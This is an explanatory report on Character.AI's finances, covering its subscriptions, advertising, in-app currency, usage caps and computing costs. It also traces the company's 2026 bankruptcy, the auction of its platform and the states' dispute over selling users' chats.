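# How Character.AI tried to make money: subscriptions, advertising and the economics of heavy use

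## The company, its free product and its bankruptcy

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people exchange written messages with characters played by a computer program. Some characters imitate figures from films, games or books, and others act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Users make the characters, and Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that anyone can give a character a personality and publish it for the community. Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the service, opened it to the public in September 2022 and kept chat free. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when about 12 million people a month were still using the service.

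Character.AI's users return to the same character for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers. A social network also stores what its users write, but it mostly sends out copies of existing material, while Character.AI has to generate each reply when a user asks for it. Its large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, first takes in the character's description and the recent conversation. It then composes the reply a word or part of a word at a time, and each step requires a new round of calculation on expensive processors.

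A company's compute cost is what it pays for the computers that do this work. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that this cost rises with every conversation. A free user who chats all evening therefore costs Character.AI more than one who sends three messages, though neither pays anything.

Character.AI had a freemium business model, in which the basic product is free and a minority of users pay for extras. This model suits software well when each additional free user costs the seller almost nothing, but additional users added appreciably to Character.AI's costs. The company introduced a paid tier, c.ai+, in May 2023 and advertising in mid-2025.

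Character.AI had 12 million monthly active users, meaning people who used the service at least once in a given month, according to a sworn declaration filed on 13 October 2026 by Colin Adams, the chief executive who took the company into bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, by the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026), describes the declaration in detail. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in a court notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes, and one of the company's own motions counted some 163 million current and past users. The 163 million includes everyone who signed up and later left, so it doesn't show how many people the company was serving. Adams's sworn figure is the better guide to monthly users, although he did not specify the month.

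Character.AI took in $5.3 million in August 2026, an annualized run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $64 million. The company never took in that much in an actual year.

### From start-up to Google licence

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) recounts that the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in March 2023, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The paid tier was still two months away, so investors were paying for the technology, the founders and a fast-growing audience.

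In August 2024 both founders went back to Google. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes their exit as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Days later Dominic Perella, the general counsel who had become interim chief executive, faced about 100 employees at a staff retreat. Google had licensed the technology and hired the people it most wanted instead of buying the company. McKim's *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026) presents this as an unusual way of "acquiring" a start-up. The app, its users and its legal liabilities stayed with Character Technologies.

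Very little of the $2.7 billion can have stayed in the company. It had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy, 26 months after the August 2024 deal. Adams put its operating loss in 2026 at $8–9 million a month. At that rate, it would have lost between $208 million and $234 million since the deal. Adding the remaining cash gives a total of less than $300 million, or roughly a tenth of the reported price. This estimate is crude, since losses in 2024 and 2025 may have been higher or lower than in 2026, but to spend the whole sum, a company of about 100 people would have had to lose around $100 million a month. Most of the money almost certainly went to shareholders, including the founders. The reported price is therefore a poor measure of how much the company had available to pay for free chat.

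The deal also changed the company's strategy. Perella told the Financial Times that Character.AI had largely given up building large language models against richer competitors and would concentrate on its consumer app, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. It switched from proprietary models to open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained model so that others can run and adapt it. This spared the company most of the expense of training a model from scratch, but it still had to pay for the computers that generated each reply. Karandeep Anand succeeded Perella as chief executive in 2025 and ran the company until shortly before the bankruptcy.

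By then parents were suing the company. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports several suits alleging that their teenagers had died by suicide or hurt themselves after using the app. One was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024; Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links his breakdown to a sexual and romantic relationship with a character. The company stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025 and settled multiple suits in January 2026. Insurers evidently paid part of the settlements, because the company later listed their reimbursements among its receipts. The company still faced a suit from Kentucky, whose Attorney General's *Complaint* also named Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, and investigations by other states and foreign regulators.

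### The Chapter 11 filing

Character Technologies filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (case 26-11603), planning a sale from the start. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself.

Adams publicly blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In court, the company put more weight on cost. Its lawyers wrote in each motion that the expense of developing the platform, along with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash flow "to support its business in the present form" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Koebler reads the filings as an admission that the business was unsustainable even without the legal trouble.

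Monthly revenue of $5.3 million and an operating loss of $8–9 million imply costs of about $13–14 million a month, so the company was spending around two and a half times what it earned. Start-ups often sustain losses on that scale for years if investors or a buyer will cover them. Rijo (2026) reports that 28 potential buyers produced only one offer, which was unusable, and that the company's banker attributed the lack of interest to litigation and regulatory risk. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it still had enough cash to cover about seven months of losses, but no one in prospect to provide more.

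Most of its staff had already accepted jobs at Disney, which had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over the use of its copyrighted characters. Disney hired Anand as its first chief technology officer in September 2026, and many of his technical team went with him (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). Of the 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs there. Eighteen people remained on the payroll in mid-October, six of them on the platform's safety team, and the company expected only eight to stay until the case ended. Adams came from Areté Partners, which the company proposed as its financial adviser.

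Disney also wanted the technology. It had paid Character.AI $7.5 million by the time of the filing and offered $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property. The offer resembles Google's deal two years earlier, in which the larger company took a licence and the engineers but not the app, though Disney's price was less than a hundredth of Google's. In October, Character.AI expected to shut the app down after a sale unless a buyer wanted to run it.

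### The auction

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt company to sell assets free of most earlier claims on them, if the judge approves. Such sales commonly begin with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum for an auction and who may collect a fee if someone else wins. Disney was the stalking horse for the licence. The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking horse for the platform. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on certain liabilities, and stood to receive $350,000 if another bidder won.

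The choice attracted attention because Smirks and Pangs was one day old. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that its backers incorporated it on 13 November and that Character.AI selected it the next day. The company asked the court to keep the financial sponsor's name confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the name be disclosed. The sponsor was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

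The auction took place on 1 December, and the company published the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the rest was non-cash consideration. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, the platform will go to another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC. Disney won its licence, along with some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The licence is perpetual but non-exclusive, so the app's new owner can keep using the same technology.

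The two bids total a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The bid for the platform equals roughly six months of revenue at the August rate. That is a low price for a service with 12 million monthly users, but the buyer is also taking on a business that loses more each month than it earns.

### The dispute over users' chats

The buyer was also to receive the users' accounts and everything they had written. Within two days of the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. Forty had joined by the time the Minnesota Attorney General published *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract still left out all nine conditions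 the states had asked for. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November allowed the chats to move without further consent from users, and the company's privacy promises were to lapse at closing, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

Later that month 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice. It also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The states argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell this information and that state law forbade the sale, particularly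 of sensitive chats and those that users had written as minors. They asked the court to exclude at least those chats. They objected separately to Disney's licence, although it does not include the chats. North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

The company's announcement of 2 December only partly met the states' demand. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, saying the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. It also said that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' conversations would still transfer. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15 now has an adult's account, and the announcement contains no promise to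 remove those older chats. An exclusion based on recorded age can also miss children who gave a false birth date.

Both sales still needed the approval of Judge Brendan Shannon when Faisal (2026) published *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* on 6 December 2026. The court had moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. If the judge approved the sales, the company expected to complete them on or about 31 December.

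## What users and advertisers paid for

Character.AI earned money from subscriptions and from ads shown to users who didn't subscribe. It also had an in-app currency, Charms, which people could earn or buy. The most reliable revenue figures come from the Adams declaration, as Rijo reports it.

| Source of income | Earliest sworn monthly figure | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million | 4.7-fold in 31 months |
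| Advertising | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million | 5-fold in 13 months |
| Total | – | $5.3 million | – |

Advertising grew from nothing to 47% of revenue in little more than a year. Subscriptions and advertising together account for the whole $5.3 million, leaving nothing to attribute separately to Charms. Either Adams counted sales of Charms under one of those two headings, most likely subscriptions, or they were too small to show in figures rounded to the nearest $100,000.

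Character.AI received subscription payments through the payment processor Stripe, mobile app purchases through the Apple and Google app stores, and bank transfers from advertising partners, according to Rijo's description of the court motion on the company's bank accounts.

### c.ai+

Character.AI launched its subscription at $9.99 a month in May 2023, when its servers could not always keep up with demand. Free users got much the same product, but at busy times they had to sit in a virtual waiting room before they could chat. Subscribers skipped the waiting room, got faster replies and could try new features early. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, also lists voice calls with characters as a benefit and group chat rooms as an example of early access.

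By 2026 c.ai+ offered more, including better models and better memory, which let a character keep track of more of a long story. Subscribers saw no ads and were exempt from the limits the company introduced for free users that March. The price was still $9.99 in February, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026). In October the company announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and assured subscribers that their plans remained active and billing was "unchanged for now".

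The better models and memory added to what free users had. The other two benefits, an ad-free app and unlimited alternative replies, exempted subscribers from ads and limits the company had recently introduced. Both benefits were free in 2024 but required a $9.99 monthly subscription in 2026.

In Reddit threads that PiunikaWeb collected, some users argued that more people would subscribe if the subscription cost less. That is plausible, especially for a young audience, but existing subscribers would also have paid less. At $4.99 a month, the company would have needed twice as many subscribers to bring in the same revenue, and each new one would have added to its costs by using the better models.

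### Advertising

Adams dated the launch of in-app advertising to mid-2025, with July as the first full month. Sacra dates early ads from Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, and Webtoon, an online comics platform, to 2024. These ads appeared in the app's social feed, where users could scroll through posts instead of chatting. Adams's date is more credible, partly because he gave it under oath. It also fits *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, an article on the website AINews, which credits both the feed and the two partnerships to Karandeep Anand, who only became chief executive in 2025.

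Users soon began to see ads when they opened a character or switched to another one, and in October 2025 a few reported seeing ads in the middle of a chat. Complaints about these rose sharply on 26 February 2026. Some users said an ad had erased the message they were typing, which is especially annoying on Character.AI because a single message can be a long passage of fiction.

Some of the interruptions in February may have been caused by a fault. PiunikaWeb at first took the complaints as a sign of a wider rollout, then added that a moderator on Character.AI's Discord server had said the team knew about the problem. Some users suspected that newly added banner ads had accidentally set off more intrusive ones. The next day the company defended advertising in general, saying that it helped pay for running the AI. It told users they could avoid "banners and pop-up ads" by subscribing, or spend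 Charms on a temporary ad-free pass, and it asked them to report offensive ads. So the company did intend to show banners and pop-ups to free users that spring.

In March 2026 Character.AI signed what Adams called an "amended programmatic revenue-share and incentive arrangement" with a large ad provider. In programmatic advertising, software sells ad space as it becomes available, usually by auction. The app supplies the space, the provider finds an advertiser, and under a revenue-share agreement the two divide the proceeds. The word "amended" implies that the company was already working with this provider. Advertising revenue reached $2.5 million a month by August, but one of the two sworn figures is from before the deal and the other from after it, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the new terms.

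The $2.5 million comes to about 21 cents a month for each of the roughly 11.7 million monthly users who were not subscribers. One subscriber at full price brought in as much as 47 average free users. Revenue per free user varied a lot, since someone who chats for hours sees more ads than someone who visits once, and advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries. Even so, a free user would have had to see many times the average number of ads to bring in more than a subscription would.

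#### Who served the ads, and to whom

Adams did not name the provider in the March deal or the "multiple advertising networks" that Character.AI used from the start. The company's lawyers mentioned only "advertising partners" in their motion about its bank accounts. Ads for Yelp and Webtoon appeared in the app, but that doesn't show who placed them.

Judging by the sale documents, at least some of Character.AI's advertising was probably personalised. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assets Smirks and Pangs bid for in November included the company's accounts for earning money from third-party ads, and its advertising and analytics data. The assets also included records of users' consents, age checks and choices to opt out of having their data used for advertising. Companies usually offer such opt-outs when they or their partners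 use personal information to select ads.

An ad network can choose ads based on a user's country, device and activity in other apps without seeing any conversations. Character.AI had far more intimate material on its servers, including what people had told characters about their relationships and mental health. No evidence has emerged that the company used chats to target ads or gave them to advertisers.

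Minors were certainly using the app when the ads arrived. Character.AI ran ads for at least three months before it began to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025. Unless it turned ads off for the roughly 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, some of those minors will have seen them, and there is no public evidence of whether it did. Turning ads off for those accounts would not have covered children who had registered as adults.

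### Charms and metering

Character.AI sold some subscriber benefits in small amounts to people without the $9.99 subscription. Free users could spend Charms, an in-app currency, on an hour without ads. From March 2026, users could also spend Charms on extra uses of features that the company had begun to ration.

Character.AI announced the caps on Discord, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported them on 11 March. They applied to three features:

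- Swipes, which replace a character's latest reply with a new one.
- Go-ons, which make the character continue without waiting for the user to write anything.
- Memos, the app's playback feature.

The company said it needed the caps to manage its infrastructure costs. Swipes add to those costs because each time a user rejects a reply and swipes for another, the model writes a complete new one. A person who swipes nine times before settling uses ten replies' worth of computing to move the story forward by one. Ordinary messages were not capped, so free users could still talk to characters, but they had fewer chances to replace a reply they disliked.

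By 18 March some free users were seeing a prompt that they had used up their daily Swipes. The app offered more in exchange for Charms, or unlimited Swipes with c.ai+. Many users said the limit was ten a day, but others pointed out that nobody had confirmed this, and some complained that the cap covered all their chats together instead of each character separately. PiunikaWeb could not establish how many Charms a person could realistically earn before running out. The harder Charms were to earn, the more reason the cap gave users to pay.

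Reddit users reacted with hostility. In one thread with more than 2,400 upvotes, users objected that Swipes and Go-ons had been free since the beginning. The top commenter in another wrote that the change "screams that they're struggling to keep C.AI profitable". People who post about an app on Reddit are likely to be among its keenest users, so they are a poor guide to how the average person felt, but they were also the most likely to run into the caps. The commenter was right, as the company filed for bankruptcy seven months later.

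Metering could help the company's finances even if nobody paid, because a user who reached the cap and waited until the next day saved the company the cost of further replies. This makes the policy hard to judge from revenue alone. The sworn figures for August include any extra subscriptions and Charms purchases the caps produced, but not the computing costs they saved.

### Tools for creators

Other users created most of the characters that people paid to talk to, and Character.AI kept adding tools for these creators. In 2025 it introduced the social feed, along with video tools that let users animate their characters and post the results. Creators could attract an audience on the feed, where the company could also place ads. The feed suited advertising better than chat did because showing the same post to more people cost the company very little.

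In March 2026 the company was also testing two more features with a small group of users, which it mentioned in the same announcement as the caps. Lorebook lets people save lasting facts about a fictional world and its characters. The author of a fantasy story could record who rules a kingdom and which families are at war, instead of reminding the character in every new scene. Memory uses a user's past conversations to personalise later ones. PiunikaWeb noted that users had been asking for both for some time.

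There is no evidence that Character.AI ever paid creators, either through a share of advertising or subscription revenue or through a fee for each conversation. YouTube, by comparison, gives many video makers a share of the advertising revenue from their videos. People who built popular characters on Character.AI apparently got only an audience, and those on the free tier saw ads and had the same limits on Swipes as other free users.

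### Testing the earlier estimates

Before the bankruptcy, outsiders had to work out Character.AI's revenue from interviews and estimates. Some of those numbers are close to the sworn figures.

In his account of the declaration, Rijo mentions a report that the company had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024. At $9.99 each, they would have paid $1.39 million a month. Adams gave no figure for that month, but if subscription revenue rose steadily from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, it would have been about $1.38 million in December 2024. Growth is rarely that steady, so the close match is partly luck, but the reported subscriber count was evidently about right.

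The $32.2 million often given as Character.AI's 2024 revenue looks far too high. That averages almost $2.7 million a month, nearly as much as subscriptions brought in two years later, and the company had no in-app advertising in 2024 to make up the difference. If revenue grew steadily between the sworn figures, the year's total would have been about $12 million. The larger number could be right only if it included something other than sales to users, such as part of Google's licence fee.

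Sacra estimated annualized revenue of $30 million in July 2025, or $2.5 million a month. Advertising brought in $0.5 million that month, so subscriptions would have had to bring in about $2 million. Under the same assumption of steady growth, they would have brought in about $1.9 million, so Sacra's estimate is also plausible.

It allows a rough check on whether advertising drove people to subscribe. If monthly subscription revenue was indeed $2 million in July 2025, it had been rising by about $78,000 a month since January 2024. Over the following 13 months, as ads spread and the caps came in, it rose by about $62,000 a month. Making the free product worse did not cause any obvious surge in c.ai+ subscriptions. Adams attributed the long-run growth to "increased marketing and other efforts". The comparison may understate the policy's effect, however, because the company also shut teenagers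 out of open-ended chat during this period and probably lost some paying customers as a result.

Character.AI also had a target of $50 million for the end of 2025. The AINews article describes this as annualized revenue, meaning that the company hoped to be earning about $4.2 million a month by December. Its revenue for the whole year was probably around $27 million. Steady growth in both subscriptions and advertising would have brought monthly revenue to only about $3.5 million by December, and less if advertising grew mainly after the March 2026 deal. The company most likely missed the target at the end of the year and passed it at some point in the first eight months of 2026.

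### How many people subscribed

Adams didn't say how many subscribers there were, but dividing his revenue figure of $2.8 million by $9.99 gives an estimate of about 280,000, or 2.3% of 12 million monthly users. That is twice the number of subscribers reported in December 2024.

The calculation assumes that everyone paid the full monthly price and that Character.AI counted all of it as revenue. Several things could change the result:

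- **Annual plans.** People who pay for a year in advance usually get a discount. If every subscriber had done so at 20% off, each would have been worth $7.99 a month, and there would have been about 350,000 of them.
- **App-store fees.** Apple and Google generally keep between 15% and 30% of a subscription bought through their stores. If Adams's figure is what remained after a 30% fee on every subscription, it represents about 400,000 people. If he counted the full price, the estimate stays at 280,000, but the company received less than $2.8 million.
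- **Charms.** Any sales of Charms that Adams included under subscriptions would lower the number. If they came to $300,000 a month, the rest would correspond to about 250,000 subscribers.

The first two effects could also occur together. If every subscriber had bought a discounted annual plan through an app store that took a 30% fee, there would have been about 500,000 subscribers, still only 4.2% of monthly users. This is an extreme case, since at least some people subscribed through Stripe, which avoided the stores' fees.

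## What an hour of chat cost and earned

At most about 4% of Character.AI's monthly users paid for a subscription, so the company's finances depended largely on how long everyone else chatted, how much those chats cost to run, and how much advertising it could sell alongside them.

### How long people used it

When Character.AI announced its $150 million funding round in March 2023, it reported that daily use averaged more than two hours "for users who send a message". The figure comes from its press release, reprinted in MarTech Series as *Personalized Superintelligence Platform Character.AI Secures $150M in Series A Funding*, and excludes anyone who looked at a few characters and left without writing. The lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023), dropped this condition in its own announcement and credited all of the platform's "millions of users" with two hours a day.

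The company gave the two-hour figure again for August 2023, according to Quartz, and said that talking to different characters is more engaging than passively scrolling. Sacra gives a lower figure of 75 minutes for early 2024, along with a count of 20 million monthly users, though PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* dates the 20 million to February 2025. The fall from 120 minutes to 75 could reflect a change in who was counted rather than a loss of interest, since an average that includes people who open the app and write nothing is lower than one that excludes them.

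The Adams declaration again put the figure at about 120 minutes a day for "active users", with the caveat that "usage varies widely". The same sentence gives the number of monthly users as 12 million, but multiplying the two would probably overstate total use. Companies usually calculate daily minutes from the people who used the app that day. That group is probably much smaller than 12 million, because someone who opens the app on only two days in a month still counts as a monthly user. If 4 million people use the app on a typical day, for two hours each, the average across all 12 million is only 40 minutes.

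It is also unclear whether that group included teenagers. Rijo points out that Adams didn't say whether he measured the average before or after the company shut under-18s out of open-ended chat. Fortune (2025) reported that during the transition in late 2025, the company limited them to two hours a day at first and then to less. Removing teenagers would have raised the average if they chatted less than adults, and lowered it if they chatted more.

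The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in January 2026 that over 180 million people visited the website each month. That is more than the 163 million users the company had ever had, so the figure most likely counts visits rather than people.

Even a well-defined average is a poor guide to how long a typical user spends on the app. Suppose that 20% of active users spend 480 minutes a day on it and the other 80% spend 30 minutes. The mean is 0.2 × 480 + 0.8 × 30 = 120 minutes, although no user in the example spends close to that. The heavy users account for 80% of the time spent and about the same share of the cost of generating replies. Character.AI never published the real distribution, so nobody outside the company knows how closely it resembled this example.

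### The computing bill

Adams did disclose what the computers cost. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives his figures, taken from Koebler's reporting, as $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7.0 million a month. The table compares these costs with revenue, using the earlier steady-growth estimates for 2024 and 2025 revenue.

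| Period | Compute per month | Revenue per month | Compute per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | about $1.0 million | about $14 |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | about $2.3 million | about $4.40 |
| January–August 2026 | $7.0 million | $5.3 million (August only) | $1.32 |

The improvement was large, but it left compute alone costing more than the company earned.

Compute made up about 45% of costs, according to Rijo, which implies total spending of roughly $125 million in the first eight months of 2026. Salaries and benefits were $19.7 million. The $49 million or so left after compute and salaries, about $6 million a month, must have covered everything else, presumably including lawyers, settlements and marketing. Spending averaged $15.6 million a month over the eight months but was $13–14 million in August, so it was evidently still falling when the company ran out of options.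 Adams described the August loss as an improvement.

Compute spending fell partly because Character.AI had fewer users. If it had 20 million monthly users in 2025, it spent 50 cents a month on compute for each. In 2026, with 12 million, it spent 58 cents. The cost per hour may still have fallen, since the published average time spent rose from 75 to 120 minutes, but the two averages may not describe the same kind of user.

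### How replies became cheaper

Character.AI's engineers explained their early savings in posts on its research blog in 2024, when the company still built its own models. To avoid recalculating intermediate results for every new word, a model stores them for all the text so far. In a long conversation these results take up a lot of memory, which limits how many users one processor can serve at once. The engineers designed a model that stored far less, because most of its layers used only recent text and some layers shared their stored results.

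They also stored the results of the model's earlier calculations between messages, so it did not have to process the whole conversation again whenever the user replied. This matters a lot on an app where people continue the same story for weeks. They also trained the model to calculate with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. The company said that by June 2024 these changes had cut the cost of serving users by a factor of 33 since late 2022.

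After the Google deal, Character.AI used open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*. It could still save results between messages and use less precise numbers, but other companies had already designed the models' layers. Adams credited later savings to cheaper graphics processors, the chips that run the models, and to "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". Post-training adapts a finished model to a particular use, in this case conversation in character.

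Another improvement in January 2026 doubled the amount of text the processors could handle and halved the cost per token (a word or part of a word), according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. But the monthly bill was only 30% lower than in 2025. The change may have covered only some of the company's models, or users may have generated more text. Part of the bill also paid for work other than generating replies, such as post-training.

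### The average user and the average hour

Compute cost $7.0 million, or 58 cents a month for each of the 12 million monthly users. Revenue was $5.3 million, or 44 cents per user. The average user therefore brought in 14 cents a month less than their compute cost, before staff and legal expenses.

This compares average monthly compute costs over eight months with revenue for August alone, because Adams gives a total for compute and a monthly figure for revenue from August. Compute costs in August were probably below the average. If compute was still 45% of costs that month, it cost between $6.0 million and $6.4 million, or 50 to 54 cents per user, which is still more than the 44 cents of revenue per user.

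The cost of an hour is harder to work out because it depends on how many people used the app each day. The next table assumes that each daily user spent 120 minutes a day on the app for a 30-day month.

| Daily users | Hours per month | Compute per hour | Revenue per hour | Compute ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 120 million | 5.8 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.32 |
| 4 million | 240 million | 2.9 cents | 2.2 cents | 1.32 |
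| 6 million | 360 million | 1.9 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.32 |
| 12 million | 720 million | 1.0 cent | 0.7 cents | 1.32 |

Character.AI spent about $1.32 on compute for every dollar it took in, whatever the true number of daily users, because the number of hours changes both costs and revenue in the same proportion.

Query volume helps to narrow the range. According to Sacra, Character.AI and its infrastructure partners said the service handled more than 1 billion queries a day. With 2 million daily users, each would account for a query every 14 seconds for two hours, which is hard to believe unless many queries were automatic, such as safety checks. With 4 million, it would be one every 29 seconds, which is fast but possible for someone sending short messages and asking for alternative replies. About 3 cents an hour is therefore a reasonable working figure.

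By the same count, a single query cost roughly a fiftieth of a cent in compute, so a dollar covered more than 4,000 of them. But Character.AI was handling about 30 billion queries a month, and most of its users paid nothing.

### What one more hour did

An extra hour of chat could have cost more or less than the average, depending on the time of day. A company needs enough processors for its busiest period, so an extra hour at a quiet time may use machines that would otherwise sit idle, while one at the evening peak may require more machines. The average is still a useful guide to how costs changed when users as a whole chatted more.

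For a c.ai+ subscriber, the extra hour added about 3 cents of cost and no direct revenue, since the fee was the same $9.99 however much they chatted. It could help indirectly, because frequent users are more likely to keep paying. At the average cost, a subscriber would have had to chat for more than 11 hours a day to use up the whole fee. But subscribers had better models, and Apple or Google could take up to 30% of the price. If those models cost twice as much to run and the company kept $6.99, the limit falls to four hours a day, which the heaviest users may well have exceeded.

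Most subscribers probably paid more than their compute cost. One full-price subscription paid for the compute of about 17 average users, but Character.AI had roughly 42 free users for every subscriber, so ads had to cover the rest.

Ad revenue rose as people spent more time in the app, but not by enough to cover the cost of their chats. If free users accounted for 90% of all hours, their chats used $6.3 million of compute a month, and ads recovered $2.5 million, about 40%. Even if subscribers accounted for a quarter of the hours, ads would have covered less than half of what free users cost. Unless additional ads earned much more than existing ones, the company lost more money on free users the longer they stayed.

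An ad shown when someone opens a character brings in the same amount whether the conversation lasts five minutes or three hours. Ads in the middle of a chat, which users particularly disliked, could bring in more as the conversation went on and costs rose. But advertisers gain little the twentieth time the same person sees an ad, and irritated users may leave.

Metering also tied income to use. Once Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, a free user who chatted for an extra hour could reach a cap and make a purchase. Ordinary messages had no cap, though, so someone who never asked for alternative replies could chat for hours at the company's expense.

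At a fiftieth of a cent per query, a one-dollar purchase would have paid for thousands of extra replies. Metering could therefore have been very profitable per sale, and its weakness was most likely that too few people bought anything. Metering and advertising both bring in more money when users spend more time or send more messages. With a flat subscription, heavier use raises revenue only indirectly, by giving people a reason to renew.

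### Can companion chatbots pay for themselves?

Koebler treats the bankruptcy as one of the first signs of a collapsing AI bubble. The figures for 2026 support his view that legal trouble was not the only reason the company failed. Compute and staff alone cost about $9.5 million a month on average, against revenue of $5.3 million, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, settlements, marketing or anything else.

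These figures give less support to the idea that no such business can work. Compute costs per dollar of revenue had fallen by about 90% in two years. Halving compute costs once more, with no change in staff, would have brought the two main costs down to about $6 million a month, not far above August's revenue. Revenue had risen by a little over $200,000 a month since July 2025. At that pace, without further cuts, it would have needed another 20 months or so to cover compute and staff, but Character.AI had enough cash for only about seven.

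The most useful comparison is with Chai, a rival that also lets people create characters and chat with them, mainly in a mobile app. Chowdhry (2025), in *CHAI*, repeats the company's announcement that its annual recurring revenue, much the same measure as an annualized run rate, rose from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $48 million by the end of October. The October figure works out to $4 million a month, when Character.AI was probably earning a little over $3 million.

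Chai did not obviously earn more from each user than Character.AI did. Sacra puts Chai's annualized revenue at about $40 million and its user count at more than 10 million. If those are monthly users, each brought in at most 33 cents a month, compared with 44 cents at Character.AI. If Chai had also spent 58 cents per user on compute, as Character.AI did, it would have lost money on the average user. To avoid that loss, it would have had to keep its compute cost to little more than half that amount.

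Chai tried to keep that cost low by building its own smaller models, which need fewer calculations for each word, and storing each of their numbers in 4 bits. A model that only has to play a role can do without much of what a general-purpose assistant needs. Chai also aimed its advertising at people likely to use the app heavily and spend money over a long period. Character.AI, by contrast, had built a huge free audience before it had much to sell.

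None of this proves that Chai was profitable. The company said it expected to recover the cost of attracting a customer in less than a year, but that is a forecast about marketing, not a profit for the whole business. It also received computing resources and capital support from the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Chai's figures are good evidence that people will pay for companion chat, but weaker evidence that they pay enough to cover its costs.

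Demand was growing across the market too. Companion apps took in $150 million through mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS. Some relied much less on free users than Character.AI did. According to Sacra, Replika, an older app in which people usually talk to a single companion, has a much smaller audience but earns more per user because it concentrates on subscriptions. A smaller service with a higher proportion of paying users doesn't need advertising to fund billions of free replies.

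Character.AI's legal troubles hurt it most by depriving it of the time and money it needed. Lawsuits and investigations added to its costs, and the company gave up its teenage chat users partly because of pressure from regulators. Koebler argues that many AI companies have similarly high costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept raising money, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits from other products. Character.AI had no other business to support it, and its legal risks had deterred buyers.

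## Does revenue from heavy use conflict with users' wellbeing?

Many of the people who sued or investigated Character.AI objected to how it made money as well as what its characters wrote. Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia (2025), told the Senate Judiciary Committee that chatbot makers had designed their products to hook children, and that "children's emotional dependence means market dominance". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accused the company of a "rush to extract young people's data and sow addiction" in a statement published by Common Dreams (2024).

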